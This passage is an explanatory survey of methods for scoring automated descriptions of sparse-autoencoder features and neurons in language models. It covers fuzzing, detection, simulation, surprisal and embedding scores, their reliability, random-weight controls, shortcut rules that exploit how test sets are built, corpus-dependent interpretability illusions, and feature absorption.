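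In surprisal scoring, the scorer is a base model, a language model that has learned only to continue text and not to follow instructions. It reads the description followed by a text, and the pipeline records how probable the model finds the text. It then does the same with a default description, "Various unrelated sentences", and takes the difference:

value = log p(text | description) − log p(text | default description)

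In surprisal scoring, a good description should make activating texts less surprising. If the description is "Text related to banking and financial institutions", a sentence about the board of the Lumbee Bank should become more probable, and a sentence about the weather should not. An explainer that found no pattern and said so, by writing "Various unrelated sentences", would get a value of zero for every text, and so an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

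Embedding scoring works like a search engine, with the description phrased as the query. A small model with 400 million parameters converts the query and each text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The value for a text is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the query's, which is highest when the two point in the same direction. A model with 7 billion parameters did not give significantly better scores.

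Embedding scoring can miss features that depend on a single word, because an embedding summarises a whole text. One feature in layer 24 of Gemma 2 9B is active on "plus", as in "the cost of the unit itself, plus installation and construction costs". Its description mentions logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator used this to pick out "plus", and the simulation score was 0.73. The embedding score was only 0.43, because a sentence about installation costs has little in common with a description of conjunctions.

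### Costs and agreement

The table gives estimated costs with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 texts per feature, except for embedding scoring, which uses a much smaller model. The correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the descriptions. Paulo and colleagues calculated the correlations with simulation from 800 descriptions.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
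|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 or $18,700 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Simulation can be run in two ways, which differ in cost. In the cheaper one, the prompt contains the whole text with the word "unknown" in place of each activation, and the pipeline reads the probabilities of the possible numbers at every position in one pass. This requires access to the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, which the providers of the best closed models do not offer. The other way uses a separate prompt for every token, which would cost an estimated $219,100 per 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator.

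A scorer stronger than the 70-billion-parameter Llama helps little on the yes-or-no tasks. Claude and that Llama both gave a median fuzzing score of 0.76, and Claude's median detection score was slightly lower. For simulation, Claude's median was higher, at 0.33 against 0.29. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama as the scorer, fuzzing and detection scores both fell to 0.70. Scores therefore depend partly on the scorer, so descriptions should be compared only when the same scorer has judged them.

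Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend mainly on which tokens are active. Surprisal, embedding and detection scores depend mostly on what kind of text the feature is active on. Surprisal correlates with embedding at 0.79, and detection correlates with embedding at 0.71 and with surprisal at 0.62.

Human raters judged 81 descriptions against 700 texts, at least five per feature. They chose from four options, ranging from a description unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. With only 81 descriptions, the differences in how closely fuzzing, simulation and detection match human judgement could be noise, but surprisal and embedding are clearly further from it. No option covered descriptions that are too broad, so the ratings mostly reflect recall.

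Fuzzing and detection scores can differ widely, as they do for feature 2 in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B. Llama described this feature as verbs that connect a subject with more information, "often in a formal or descriptive tone." The feature is active on phrases such as "is needed" and "is". When these words were marked, the scorer recognised them as linking verbs, and the fuzzing score was 0.90. But almost any text contains a linking verb, so the scorer couldn't use the description to tell which texts activate the feature, and the detection score was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

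Llama described feature 281 as URLs or hyperlinks that contain query parameters, the part of a web address that requests specific data. The description scored 0.97 on fuzzing, where the marked tokens were either in a link or obviously not. It scored only 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which parts of each URL would activate the feature, and the description doesn't specify them. The description is useful for learning what the feature is about, but not for predicting its value on a given token.

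Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that the description names the right words but omits their context.

### Scoring the same feature again

If scores measure something about a feature, they should stay about the same when a researcher repeats the process. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the description one at a time, and always used Gemini Flash as the scorer.

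Their measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between features divided by the total variance. It is 1 if every feature gets the same score in every run, and about 0 if a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. They call values below 0.5 poor. In each cell of the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
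|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |

Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, and its scores changed a lot even when only the wording of the description changed. This is hard to reconcile with fuzzing having the highest correlation with human ratings, but the two teams ran it differently. Van der Ben and colleagues calculated an AUROC from judgements about tokens, whereas Paulo's scorer accepted or rejected whole texts. The intraclass correlation is also low whenever the features in a sample are about equally easy to describe, even if the scoring is careful.

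The low values for a new draw of examples are more worrying, because every pipeline involves an arbitrary draw. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as expected by chance. Scores also changed between corpora. Some of this may reflect a real difference, since a feature that responds to legal language may be harder to describe from computer code, but scores were unstable even between two collections of general web text.

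Averages over many features were much steadier than scores for single features. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. This is reassuring for judging whether an SAE's features are describable in general. But a catalogue lists only one score from one run for each feature, and that score could easily have been quite different.

### Broad descriptions of rare features

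Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the score ignores a certain kind of error. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, looked for this problem in 18 ways of scoring descriptions. They start with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary neuron that is active on the pets. Recall gives the description "animal" the same perfect score as the correct one, "pet". Precision gives "animal" a lower score, but it gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet".

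They then tested each score on real neurons in vision and language models. In one test, they took the correct labels for a concept, which mark the inputs it applies to, and added about as many wrong ones at random to imitate a description twice as broad as it should be. A useful score should be lower with the added labels than with the correct ones alone.

Pearson correlation on an ordinary sample fell for 99.9% of neurons. With top-and-random sampling, it fell for only 60%, because a sample full of top activating examples includes few cases where a broad description is wrong. Balanced accuracy fell for 54% and AUROC for 59%. So the scores commonly used for SAE features, including simulation in its usual form, all tend to miss when a description is too broad.

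Balanced accuracy can be high for a poor description when the feature is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 100 out of 100,000 texts, and its description fits those 100 and another 100. Half of the texts that the description fits don't activate the feature. But the description correctly excludes 99,800 of the 99,900 non-activating texts, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. The correlation between whether the description fits and whether the feature is active, each coded as 1 or 0, would be 0.71 over all 100,000 texts. A pipeline that draws 100 random non-activating texts has only about a one in ten chance of including any that the description wrongly fits.

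SAE features are often this rare, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Most of their features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so random non-activating texts rarely contain the word the feature responds to, and a description such as "the word 'stop'" would pass easily. They suggest using harder non-activating texts, which activate features with similar decoder directions, to test whether a description can separate a feature from its neighbours. EleutherAI had tried this in 2024 but left the results in an appendix because the method did not fully account for features that are active together.

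### What counts as a high score

Detection and fuzzing scores effectively start at 0.5, which makes bad descriptions look better than they are. Random descriptions scored 0.51. Paulo and colleagues also ran the full pipeline on an untrained SAE with random weights, and the medians were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection. This is roughly what an explainer can achieve with features that training has not shaped. For a trained SAE, the medians were about 0.75.

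It is hard to tell whether a description that scores 0.58 on fuzzing has captured anything about its feature, because a quarter of the random descriptions scored above 0.57 and a quarter of those for the untrained SAE scored above 0.60. Simulation uses a different scale, on which random descriptions have a median of −0.02. A score of 0.3 is typical for a trained SAE feature on simulation but much worse than guessing on detection.

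A low score also doesn't show whether the description or the feature is at fault. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* that any score that depends on a description mixes up the quality of the description with how interpretable the feature is. A pipeline with a cut-off of 0.6 would have discarded the vague description of the food feature from Paulo's sampling experiment, although a better description of the same feature scored 0.89.

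## What a high score does not show

A high score does not show that the description is right, that the feature is a real unit the SAE discovered, or that the subject model learned to compute the feature. Any of these can be false when the score is high, so each needs its own evidence. Researchers usually check by running the pipeline on a control that lacks the property in question, such as a model with random weights, and seeing whether the score falls.

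### Models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models from the open Pythia family. They chose models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model at step 0, before any training
- the trained model with random numbers in place of all its weights, matched to the mean and variance of each original matrix
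- the same, but with the original token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input
- a control, in which the trained model receives new random numbers for a token every time the token appears

The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the control scored close to chance. For two of the smaller models, the team also trained the SAEs on ten times as much text, which made little difference.

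Paulo and colleagues had found scores barely above chance for an SAE with random weights applied to a trained subject model. Heap's experiment instead applied a trained SAE to a random subject model. SAE training can therefore raise the score substantially even when the subject model has learned nothing.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues got a different result from a similar control in 2023. According to Heap and colleagues, the automatic scores in that study clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from one with randomised weights. The two findings are compatible, because Heap's team also saw lower scores for randomised versions of small models such as Pythia 70M, and the gap narrowed as the models got larger. Scores that distinguish a small trained model from its randomised version may therefore not do so for a large model.

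Even a random network can have features to describe. A transformer with random weights starts from the same list of numbers each time the word "papers" appears, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. The control removes this regularity.

Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few active concepts z, so that x = Dz + noise, where each column of D is the direction of one concept. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

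Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the same few concepts are active. An SAE can search for the new directions just as it could for the old ones. In small experiments with artificial data and word vectors, a random two-layer network even seemed to make its input somewhat sparser. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of the text or add to it.

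One possible defense of the scores is that SAEs on random models mostly find features for single tokens, which are easy to describe. A feature that responds to "papers" should get a high score if its description mentions "papers". On this view, the scores are correct, and the only problem is that their average doesn't show that trained models have more interesting features.

To examine this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. They took the top activating examples that the explainer had seen and calculated the share p_v of the feature's total activation that falls on each token v. The entropy of these shares is

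H = −Σ p_v log p_v

The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and log 8 if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, it was generally lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

The researchers then plotted entropy against the fuzzing score for individual features of the largest model. In the randomised versions, features with higher entropy tended to have lower scores, so the well-described features were mostly tied to one or a few tokens. In the trained version this relationship was weaker, and some features had both high entropy and high scores. Researchers hope to find features like these, which respond to many different words but still fit a description. High entropy alone doesn't identify them, because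 the control had high entropy throughout and almost no describable features.

The defence is largely right about what kind of features random models have. But it also implies that an average score can't distinguish a dictionary of single-token features from one that captures what the model learned. So we can't infer what the model computes from the score, even when every description is accurate.

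Single-token features aren't always described well either. One feature in a randomised model activates on the token "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". Llama described it as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts".

Heap and colleagues tested only the Pythia family, and they don't claim that SAEs on trained models capture nothing beyond what a random model has. They also mention an earlier chess study in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Language may be a harder case for the random-model control because most words and topics are already rare in the raw text. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be.

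### SAEs with random parts

The opposite control keeps the trained model and makes part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this mainly with the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 73,728 features. They built three crippled versions of each SAE:

| Version | What stays random | What can still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | the decoder directions | the encoder |
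| Soft-frozen decoder | the decoder directions, mostly: each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | the encoder, and the directions within that limit |
| Frozen encoder | the encoder rows | the activation thresholds and the decoder |

The interpretability score was based on 200 features per SAE, excluding dead ones. GPT-4o mini described each feature from up to 15 of its top activating texts, then did a detection test on 100 new texts, half of which activated the feature. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 and the fully trained one 0.90. Their scores were also close for isolating known concepts in single features (0.69 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.72 for the trained one) and for editing facts in the model's output (0.73 and 0.72).

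Some features from the crippled SAEs seemed quite abstract. Their descriptions included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals" and time expressions about future events and deadlines.

However, a soft-frozen direction is still partly learned. If a direction of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point, the part at right angles to the start has length 0.6, and training can change where that part points. The result still shows that a direction can stay very close to a random start without much loss in score. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.8 is a tight limit.

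More importantly, freezing the decoder still leaves the encoder free to learn, and the encoder alone determines when a feature is active. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a public Gemma 2 2B SAE, so that each feature kept its activations but got another feature's direction. The description score stayed at 0.790, but the score on a test of whether the features could change one fact about an entity without disturbing others fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

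A description score based on activations therefore provides no evidence about what a feature contributes to the model. This makes Korznikov's 0.87 less surprising, because an SAE with a free encoder can learn to activate its features on coherent sets of texts even if the directions it adds to the reconstruction are nearly arbitrary. The researchers offer a similar hypothesis, that the encoder learns to select a few useful directions from a large random collection.

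Freezing the encoder is the better test of whether learned activation patterns matter, and it lowered scores much more. Only about 30% of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-encoder SAE scored above 0.7. Chanin tried a random SAE with a threshold tuned so that about as many features were active per token as in the original. It scored 0.694 on average, against 0.790 for the original. The scores do distinguish a trained encoder from a random one, but the random one's average is high enough that someone who saw it without the comparison might well take it for a modest success.

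People also find patterns in random directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a test in which annotators looked at sets of sentences and recorded whether they saw a pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives these results:

| How the sentences were chosen | Sets | Share with a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a single number in the model's list | 25 | 80% |
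| Most activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The annotators rarely found a pattern in random sentences, so they weren't just seeing patterns everywhere. Sentences that lie far along any direction in a model's space probably tend to resemble one another. A pattern in the top activating examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction is special.

These results mean that a high score doesn't show that a direction is one of the units into which the model's activity naturally divides, even if the description correctly states when the direction is active. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs find such units by using artificial data whose underlying directions they knew. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers, made by adding together about 20 directions out of 3,200, some of which appeared far more often than others. Three of the four SAE designs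 they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common, although the reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

Neither Korznikov nor Chanin could check description scores this way, because artificial activations have no text to describe. Korznikov and colleagues regard their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict against SAEs. They suggest that developers of new SAEs report how much better these perform than the frozen versions.

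### Scoring without the description

Controls with random models and SAEs rest on the assumption that the score measures the description. Chen tested this assumption in December 2026 by looking for rules that score well using only traces of how the pipeline built the test, without the description or the text.

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing runs contain such a trace. A typical run for GPT-2 Small has twenty activating snippets and five non-activating ones. In each activating snippet, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the snippet's highest. In each non-activating snippet, it marks random tokens, as many as the average number of active tokens in the activating snippets, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens below the 30% limit, so the non-activating snippets usually get more marks. Chen counted an average of 3.6 marks in non-activating snippets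 and 1.9 in activating ones.

Every non-activating snippet in a run has the same number of marks, so Chen's rule accepts a snippet unless it has that number. In one run, every non-activating snippet had two marks and every activating snippet had one, so the rule classified all 25 snippets correctly. Over 1,001 runs for 500 random features, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the descriptions.

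Chen gave the rule the number of marks to look for, but a scorer would have to work that number out. A variant that isn't given the number accepts every snippet with fewer marks than the highest count in the run. On 500 new features, this variant scored 0.902, while the language models scored 0.844. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks with a version of the software that also reproduced the stored order of the snippets in all 2,030 runs.

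There is a formula for how much the marks can give away. If P₊ is the distribution of marks in activating texts and P₋ the distribution in non-activating texts, the best balanced accuracy for a rule that uses only the marks is

½ (1 + TV(P₊, P₋))

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of mark patterns. For example, if 90% of activating texts and 10% of non-activating texts have fewer than three marks, TV is at least 0.8, and a rule that uses only the marks can score 0.9. If the distributions are identical, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing.

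Other test sets have similar problems. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 snippets so that the strongest activation is usually on the middle token. OpenAI's published files for its top-and-random simulation sets list the five top activating texts first. The table reports fuzzing scores as balanced accuracies and simulation scores as correlations.

| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
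| Fuzzing, GPT-2 Small, 1,001 runs | count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B, 27 runs | count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Simulation, 49 GPT-2 Small features | predict activity on the middle token | 0.720 | 0.386 |
| Simulation, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | predict activity in the first five texts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

GPT-4's input never included the order of OpenAI's files, so GPT-4 can't have used the rule in the last row. The current version of delphi no longer centres its snippets by default, but when snippets are 32 tokens long, it always marks the same position in the non-activating ones. A rule that checks this position scored 0.978 on test items that Chen built with a reimplementation of delphi's method.

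Scorers don't necessarily use a shortcut that is available to them. Chen rebuilt the GPT-2 fuzzing items so that the marks in non-activating snippets followed the same distribution as those in activating ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so Llama evidently didn't base its answers on the marks. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have relied on them a little, since it accepted activating snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, but those snippets may have been harder to judge.

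Chen directly tested whether the description matters by swapping it for another feature's. Chen ran simulation with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, on new 64-token passages with the strongest activation at a random position. Over 49 features, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.194 to 0.019. The descriptions therefore contain information about when these features are active, and at least some scorers use it. Chen has no shuffled version of the stored fuzzing runs, so the comparison doesn't cover them.

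Given Chen's results, a high score alone is not enough to conclude that a description is accurate. The scorer reached a fuzzing score of 0.84, but a rule that ignores the description did better on the same runs. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a description only if the scorer beats every such rule when given the right description and fails to beat them when given a shuffled one.

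If a shortcut raised every feature's score by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same. Chen compared Jev's simulation scores on Neuronpedia's snippets with its scores on the new passages, where the middle-token shortcut doesn't work. The rank correlation was 0.73, so the features that did well on the snippets mostly did well on the new passages too. The rank correlation between the snippet scores and those of the middle-token rule was lower, at 0.51.

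Chen also re-examined a published comparison by Paulo and colleagues, who found that a 131,000-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9B had a fuzzing score 0.03 higher than a 16,000-feature one. The counting rule did slightly worse on the larger SAE, so a scorer that used the marks would have made the difference look smaller. With matched marks, the difference changed by only 0.004.

This provides limited reassurance about published rankings. When Chen planted a shortcut in half of the features, the ranking test did not detect it in any of 200 attempts. Chen therefore concludes only that nobody has shown the rankings to be wrong.

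### Small differences between scores

Even a score that does measure the description may be too noisy to compare two SAEs or two features. For SAEs, Chanin examined SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, whose description score is an average over 1,000 random features. On one Gemma 2 2B SAE, five runs with different random seeds gave a mean of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. To be 95% confident that two SAEs differ, given one run of each, a researcher needs a gap of at least

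t × √2 × s ≈ 2.78 × 1.41 × 0.004 ≈ 0.016

Here s is the standard deviation, √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and t allows for having estimated s from only five runs. With 200 features per run, the standard deviation in Chanin's tests was about 0.010. Korznikov's comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 also used 200 features and a single run, so if its noise was similar, the gap may be partly chance.

Low noise doesn't help much if the SAEs barely differ in score. Chanin trained four SAEs, covering two designs and two levels of sparsity, and scored them repeatedly during training. The description score varied 1.8 times as much across the four SAEs as it did between checkpoints of a single SAE. For reconstruction error, the ratio was 14.2. Chanin considers ratios below 2 too low to identify the best SAE from one checkpoint. In a second set of four SAEs that differed in only one setting, the description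 score didn't reliably distinguish them. Chanin still recommends reporting the score because it is repeatable and improves steadily as an SAE trains.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared how much the SAE's design and the pipeline settings they varied affected scores. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the SAE's design for less than 7%. The design's share was largest for detection on Apertus-8B, at 11%, but the corpus accounted for 50% there. These percentages are rough because the researchers did not test every combination of settings.

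The ranking of the designs also depended on the score. On Pythia-160M, two designs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation and by 0.01 on fuzzing. If two papers use different corpora or scores, a small difference between their results may come from those choices rather than from their SAEs.

Averaging mostly explains why Chanin's standard deviation was only 0.004, while van der Ben and colleagues found very unstable scores for single features. When Chanin kept the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation of the average was about 0.002. If the errors are independent, a single feature's score would vary by about √1000 times as much, or 0.06. Van der Ben's team also used only ten activating and ten random texts per feature for detection, so one misjudged text changes a feature's score by 0.05.

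Because of this noise in the scores of single features, a higher score does not show that one feature is easier to describe than another. This matters when someone filters a catalogue by score or picks the ten highest-scoring features for an experiment. Van der Ben's team found that descriptions from different runs stayed similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot, so comparing the descriptions won't reveal the problem.

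The researchers recommend rerunning the pipeline with several draws of examples and distrusting any score with an intraclass correlation below 0.5. They acknowledge that a score can pass this check and still measure the wrong thing. Chen points out that a shortcut present in every run adds no variance, so the check can't detect it. For example, a fuzzing score could pass the check even if the non-activating texts always had twice as many marks as the activating ones.

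## Errors in the descriptions of features that have a pattern

In Meng and colleagues' sample, about half of the features with a coherent pattern had inaccurate descriptions. Such descriptions are often close to correct. They may name a word when the feature responds to a phrase, or a topic when it responds to a string of letters. They can look right to someone who checks them against a few top activating examples.

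### Specificity and sensitivity

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested features of Llama 3.1 8B that OpenAI's o4-mini had described. One feature in layer 29 was described as "references to coffee", but it is active on "coffin" as well as "coffee shop" because it responds to the letters "coff". A different coffee feature, in layer 18, is active on "coffee" and "espresso" but not on the coffee terms "portafilter", "ristretto" and "crema".

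Templeton and colleagues use the terms specificity and sensitivity for the properties that these features lack. A feature has high specificity if the concept in its description is reliably present when the feature is active, and high sensitivity if the feature is reliably active on text that matches the description. Suppose a feature is active on 100 texts, its description fits 200, and 80 texts are in both groups. The specificity is 80/100, or 0.8, and the sensitivity is 80/200, or 0.4.

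Other researchers measure the same two shares and call them precision and recall, but they don't agree on which is which. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats the description as a prediction about the neuron. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) treats the feature as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms.

| Source | Share of matching text that activates the feature | Share of activating text that matches |
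|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | sensitivity | specificity |
| *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* | precision | recall |
| Chanin and colleagues | recall | precision |

In statistics, specificity instead means the share of negative cases that a test correctly rejects. It is one of the two shares averaged to get balanced accuracy.

Low sensitivity can result from a flaw in the description or in the feature itself. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoid this ambiguity by defining sensitivity without using the description, as the probability that a feature is active on texts similar to its activating examples.

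### Weak activations

Templeton's team measured specificity at different activation levels for four features, one each for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Claude 3 Opus rated roughly 1,000 activations on a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 means the feature is irrelevant to the whole context, a 3 means it cleanly identifies the highlighted text, and the ratings in between mean the text is only loosely or vaguely related.

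The strongest activations all matched the descriptions well, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The transit feature is weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations. The strength of an activation may represent the model's confidence that the concept is present, or the feature may respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or directions that are not quite at right angles may interfere with one another. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. Only this last explanation involves an error in the description, and the ratings aren't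 enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The team was not very worried about the weakest activations, since the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. That is reasonable for studying how a feature affects the output, but it helps less when a researcher looks up a feature that was weakly active on a sentence about another landmark and finds a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. The team chose these four features because their meanings were straightforward, so ordinary features may get worse ratings.

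Strong activations can contradict a description too. Ronge and colleagues examined a feature described as "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". It activated strongly on text about exposure to loud noise and to new ideas, as expected, but also on text about a photographer adjusting the camera to get the right exposure. A feature described as the word "Morocco" and related concepts responded to the letters "mor" within other words. As with the "buffer" feature, the explainer had given a meaning to what was mostly a response to spelling. Ronge and colleagues selected these cases as warnings and did not estimate how common they are.

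### Patterns that depend on the corpus

The top activating examples depend on which texts the researchers search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT, a language model, and represented each sentence by 768 numbers from the final layer. They treated each number as the activation of one neuron and read the ten sentences from each corpus that activated that neuron most.

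Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in every corpus, but never the same one:

- In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs.
- In a set of Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event.
- In novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

A description based on any one of these corpora would have been accurate for that corpus but misleading for the other two. Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

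Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the fact that the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's space. A simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from, using only the 768 numbers. Sentences that are close together in this space also tend to have similar meanings, so the top sentences from one corpus can share a theme that the direction doesn't represent elsewhere. Annotator error may also have contributed.

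The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. A mixed corpus reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and every set of top examples came from at least two of them. The paper still warns that a neuron could reach its highest activations in only one kind of text, which would then supply all the examples.

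*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) attributes the BERT result to subtle polysemanticity. In this interpretation, neuron 221 responds to several patterns, and each corpus reveals one of them. A better description would list all the patterns, but an explainer given only the Quora examples cannot detect the others.

### Descriptions of text and effects on the model

People often assume that a description of the text that activates a neuron also describes the neuron's role in the model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL both as descriptions of the activating text and as descriptions of the neuron's role.

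For the first reading, the researchers sampled 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each description and put each into a sentence. A neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on Wednesday but not on Thursday. One for four-digit years was active on 1959 but not on 2003, and one for colours was not active on magenta. Such gaps account for the precision of 0.64 reported earlier. Within this group, GPT-4's score did not help to identify the accurate descriptions, since its correlation with the new measure of accuracy was −0.1.

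Some descriptions were also too vague to test. For example, "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", which is similarly vague about what counts.

For the second reading, the researchers changed activations inside the model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Give the model "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation.
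2. Give it "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check the answer. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

They ran tests of this kind on groups of neurons, using tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming capitals. In one condition, they chose the neurons whose descriptions best matched each task's concept. On most tasks, replacing these neurons' activations had about as much effect as replacing those of randomly chosen neurons. Only the descriptions about numbers did better than chance.

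In another condition, the researchers ignored the descriptions and chose neurons that were active on the relevant words and inactive on others. These neurons had a much larger effect than those chosen by their descriptions. The model therefore contained neurons that mattered for the tasks, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

But the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer, so even a perfect account of when one neuron is active might not have revealed an effect. The result is evidence against using single neurons as units of explanation, as well as against GPT-4's descriptions of them.

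SAE features can have clearer effects, which sometimes expose a mistake in the description. Ronge and colleagues gave Llama the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, and the model immediately wrote about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the feature described as "references to coffee", the model used other words, such as "casket", instead. The feature's effect therefore matched the letters it responds to rather than its description.

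### Words that a feature skips

Neurons that fail to respond to "Thursday" or "magenta" might simply be imprecise. SAEs have a similar problem, caused by what Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. They studied features that detect a word's first letter because the correct answer is easy to check.

Feature 6510 in a 16,000-feature SAE on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B responds to words that start with S. It detects these words fairly well but stays inactive on "short", although the model can identify that word's first letter. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead.

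Feature 1085 also carries the information about the first letter. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activity that stands for "starts with S". The decoder direction of feature 1085 aligns with the probe only about a fifth as closely as feature 6510's does. But feature 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off feature 1085 greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the S component from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

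The cause is the sparsity penalty in the SAE's loss. Every time the word is "short", the word also starts with S. Suppose the model represents these two facts by directions a and b, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. The SAE can rebuild their sum in two ways:

| Solution | Active features | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | one for a and one for b, each with activation 1 | 2λ |
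| Absorption | one for a + b, with activation 1 | √2 λ ≈ 1.41λ |

Both reconstructions are perfect, since the single feature adds a vector equal to a + b, which has length √2. The second has the lower penalty, so training favours a "short" feature that includes the S direction and an S feature that does not activate on "short". In a toy experiment with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them when they appeared independently. When one could appear only together with another, the SAE's version of the more general feature did not activate where the narrower one was active.

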